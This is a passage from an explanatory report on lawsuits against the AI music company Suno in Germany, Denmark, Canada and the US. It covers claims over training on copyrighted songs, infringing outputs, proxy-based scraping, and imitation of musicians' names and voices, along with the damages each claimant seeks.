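GEMA can enforce the ban before the judgment becomes final if it deposits security, which is €600,000 for all four parts. Suno has since retired v3.5 and v4, so enforcement would matter mainly if the ban also covered v6. German courts usually extend such orders to conduct that is essentially the same, but GEMA would have to show that v6 had also memorised the songs. The model could have done so if Warner supplied its Alphaville recordings.

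Suno said that the ruling misunderstood its technology and US law, and that it was "evaluating all available options, including an appeal", according to iMusician's *End of Year Deadlines for Digital Music Distribution 2026*. It was still considering an appeal on 2 September. Any appeal was due within one month of formal delivery of the full judgment. The full judgment was available by 13 August, so the deadline had almost certainly passed by December. Whether Suno appealed is unconfirmed, but if it didn't, the judgment is now final.

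### Koda and SOCAN

Koda, the Danish society for composers, songwriters and publishers, sued Suno in Copenhagen City Court over the use of its members' music in training. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued again* puts Koda's membership at more than 52,000. Koda names Aqua's "Barbie Girl" and MØ's "Final Song" among the works it says Suno copied, and wants Suno to get permission and pay. Suno's answer to the Danish court isn't public, but the company has generally defended its training as lawful.

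The Munich ruling doesn't bind the Danish court, but the German and Danish exceptions for text and data mining come from the same EU directive. In *Like Company*, a Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether AI training counts as copying and whether the directive's exception covers it. The answer will bind courts in both countries.

SOCAN, the Canadian performing rights society, is suing over Suno's outputs rather than its training. It lists 150 songs on Suno's service that it says copy 137 works in its repertoire, including Joni Mitchell's "Both Sides Now" and Avril Lavigne's "Sk8er Boi". SOCAN argues that Suno needs a licence to stream these songs in Canada, and its *Innovation Must Respect Human Creativity* says Suno has never had one.

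This avoids the dispute about what the models learned. One of the songs is titled "Sk8er Boi (K-pop remix) (Avril Lavigne cover)", which suggests that a user meant to make a cover, perhaps by uploading the original. If so, the song would be weak evidence that Suno's model had memorised the tune, but Suno could still need permission to stream it.

SOCAN wants damages and Suno's profits or, alternatively, C$20,000 per work, a total of C$2.74 million. It also wants C$10 million in punitive damages, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Now Canada's SOCAN sues Suno*. The bigger threat to Suno is a "wide injunction", which would cover every work SOCAN represents now or in future. Although the 150 songs predate v6, the injunction would also apply to songs made with v6. Retiring the earlier models doesn't end the claim, because Suno left users' existing songs on its service. No reply from Suno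 has been reported.

### Round Hill and Bright Data

Round Hill owns or controls all or part of 14,364 compositions. It sued Suno in California over 500 of them, including "Iris" and "Total Eclipse of the Heart", and plans to add thousands more. It alleges copyright infringement, circumvention of digital locks and removal of information identifying the works' owners. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, the infringement claim over the 500 works is worth $75 million. Round Hill mentions $1 billion in Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece*. Reaching that amount would take about 6,700 works, unless the other claims added a great deal.

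Round Hill is also suing Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells tools for collecting data from websites. Round Hill says Suno used Bright Data's proxies, which send requests through many different internet addresses so that a website can't easily recognise and block them. A company isn't normally liable for its customers' infringement just because it sold them a tool with substantial lawful uses, so Round Hill alleges that the services Suno bought "are only good for copyright infringement".

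The evidence includes source code from the July hack of Suno. The code lists a YouTube Music dataset of over two million clips totalling 113,879 hours, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill's Suno and Anthropic lawsuits*. The clips average about 3.4 minutes, the length of a typical song, so Suno was probably collecting whole tracks.

Round Hill wants the court to impound or destroy all unauthorised copies, including any in model weights. The Munich court's view that a model can itself be a copy supports that request. But Round Hill sued over the earlier models, and Suno says it trained v6 from scratch. To have v6 destroyed, Round Hill would have to show that v6 also contains its songs. Music Business Worldwide asked Suno for comment but published no reply.

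Independent musicians have brought similar cases. In one, a judge let claims over copyright and digital locks go ahead but not a claim under Tennessee's consumer protection law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026). Two other claimants, the licensing platform Jamendo and the production duo The American Dollar, dropped their cases in August.

### Names and voices in the Isbell case

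Jason Isbell, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle are suing in Boston on behalf of musicians generally, under state laws that protect a person's identity from commercial use. They also rely on an Illinois law that requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint, a set of measurements that can identify someone's voice. They make no copyright claim.

The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes the results of typing musicians' names into Suno with no other instructions. The prompt "buddy guy" produced a slow Chicago blues on v5.5, with singing that the plaintiffs say resembles Guy's. "Ed Calle", the name of a saxophonist from Florida, produced two Latin jazz songs on v5, each with a picture of a saxophone in the shadow of palm trees.

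The musicians conclude that Suno indexed its models by artists' names. Suno had already denied this in July, pointing to its prompt filters and its policy of leaving artists' names out of the training data. The examples suggest that the filters didn't always work, but Suno could still be right about the training data. The language models that expand Suno's prompts could have learned from ordinary text that Buddy Guy plays electric Chicago blues, then passed on that description without his name. The music model would not need to have learned his name at all. The pictures fit this explanation, since the palm trees in Calle's could not have come from the sound of his records, although Latin jazz alone might suggest the scenery.

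An expert could test this by giving the same model only the written description. If the singing still sounded as much like Guy, the description would explain the resemblance, but if it sounded like him only when the prompt included his name, the musicians would have good evidence of indexing. The result matters most for the voiceprint claim. Suno may be using a musician's identity commercially whichever part of its system recognises the name, but it can't have taken a voiceprint without measuring a voice. Suno could also object that none of the four musicians lives in Illinois.

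The plaintiffs in Jason Isbell and David Lowery's class action want damages, Suno's profits and a court order to stop Suno using musicians' voices and names without consent. They don't name a total amount, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. They also argue that a label's right to license a recording doesn't include the right to license the performer's identity. That argument could apply to v6 too. If it's correct, Warner's licence would cover a singer's record but not a song that Suno generated from her name.

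### The Presley and Eminem cases

Sony owns most of Elvis Presley's famous recordings, but other companies control his name, likeness and some of his music. Those companies sued Suno in California for copyright infringement and under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which covers imitations as well as copies of a voice. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that they submitted nearly 50 recorded examples. They want damages, an order against further infringement and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets.

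The ELVIS Act can also apply to a company that supplies software for imitating people, but only if that is the software's main purpose. Suno can point out that most of its users make songs that imitate nobody. The rights holders have a more direct claim if Suno knowingly made an imitation of Presley's voice available to the public. In a statement quoted by Henderson, Suno cited its existing filters and promised new safeguards.

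Eight Mile Style, which publishes Eminem's songs, sued in the same state over 269 works, according to The Source's *Eminem's Publisher Sues AI Platform Suno for Over $40 Million* (2026). The publisher added 108 items later in November. Klein's *Eight Mile Style Adds 108 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'* (2026) describes them as tracks that Suno used for training, but Zazoom's *La battaglia legale degli editori di Eminem contro Suno continua* (2026) describes them as examples of Suno songs that echo 26 protected works.

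The damages sought support Zazoom's version. Klein reports that Eight Mile Style is still seeking $47.7 million. US law allows up to $150,000 for infringing a work, $25,000 for removing its ownership information and $2,500 for breaking a digital lock. That adds up to $177,500 per work, or $47.7 million for 269 works. If the publisher had added 108 more works, the maximum would have risen to $66.9 million.

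Eight Mile Style also accuses Suno of taking Eminem's voice and likeness, but makes no separate legal claim over either. It may not have the right to bring one, since a publisher controls songs rather than the singer's identity. Suno maintains that its training is lawful.

Reports of the two cases don't identify the models that produced the examples. Both claimants sued about two months after v6 replaced the earlier models, but they could have collected their examples before then or found older songs on Suno's service. If any came from v6, they would be evidence that a model trained on licensed recordings can still imitate a singer or repeat a melody without permission.
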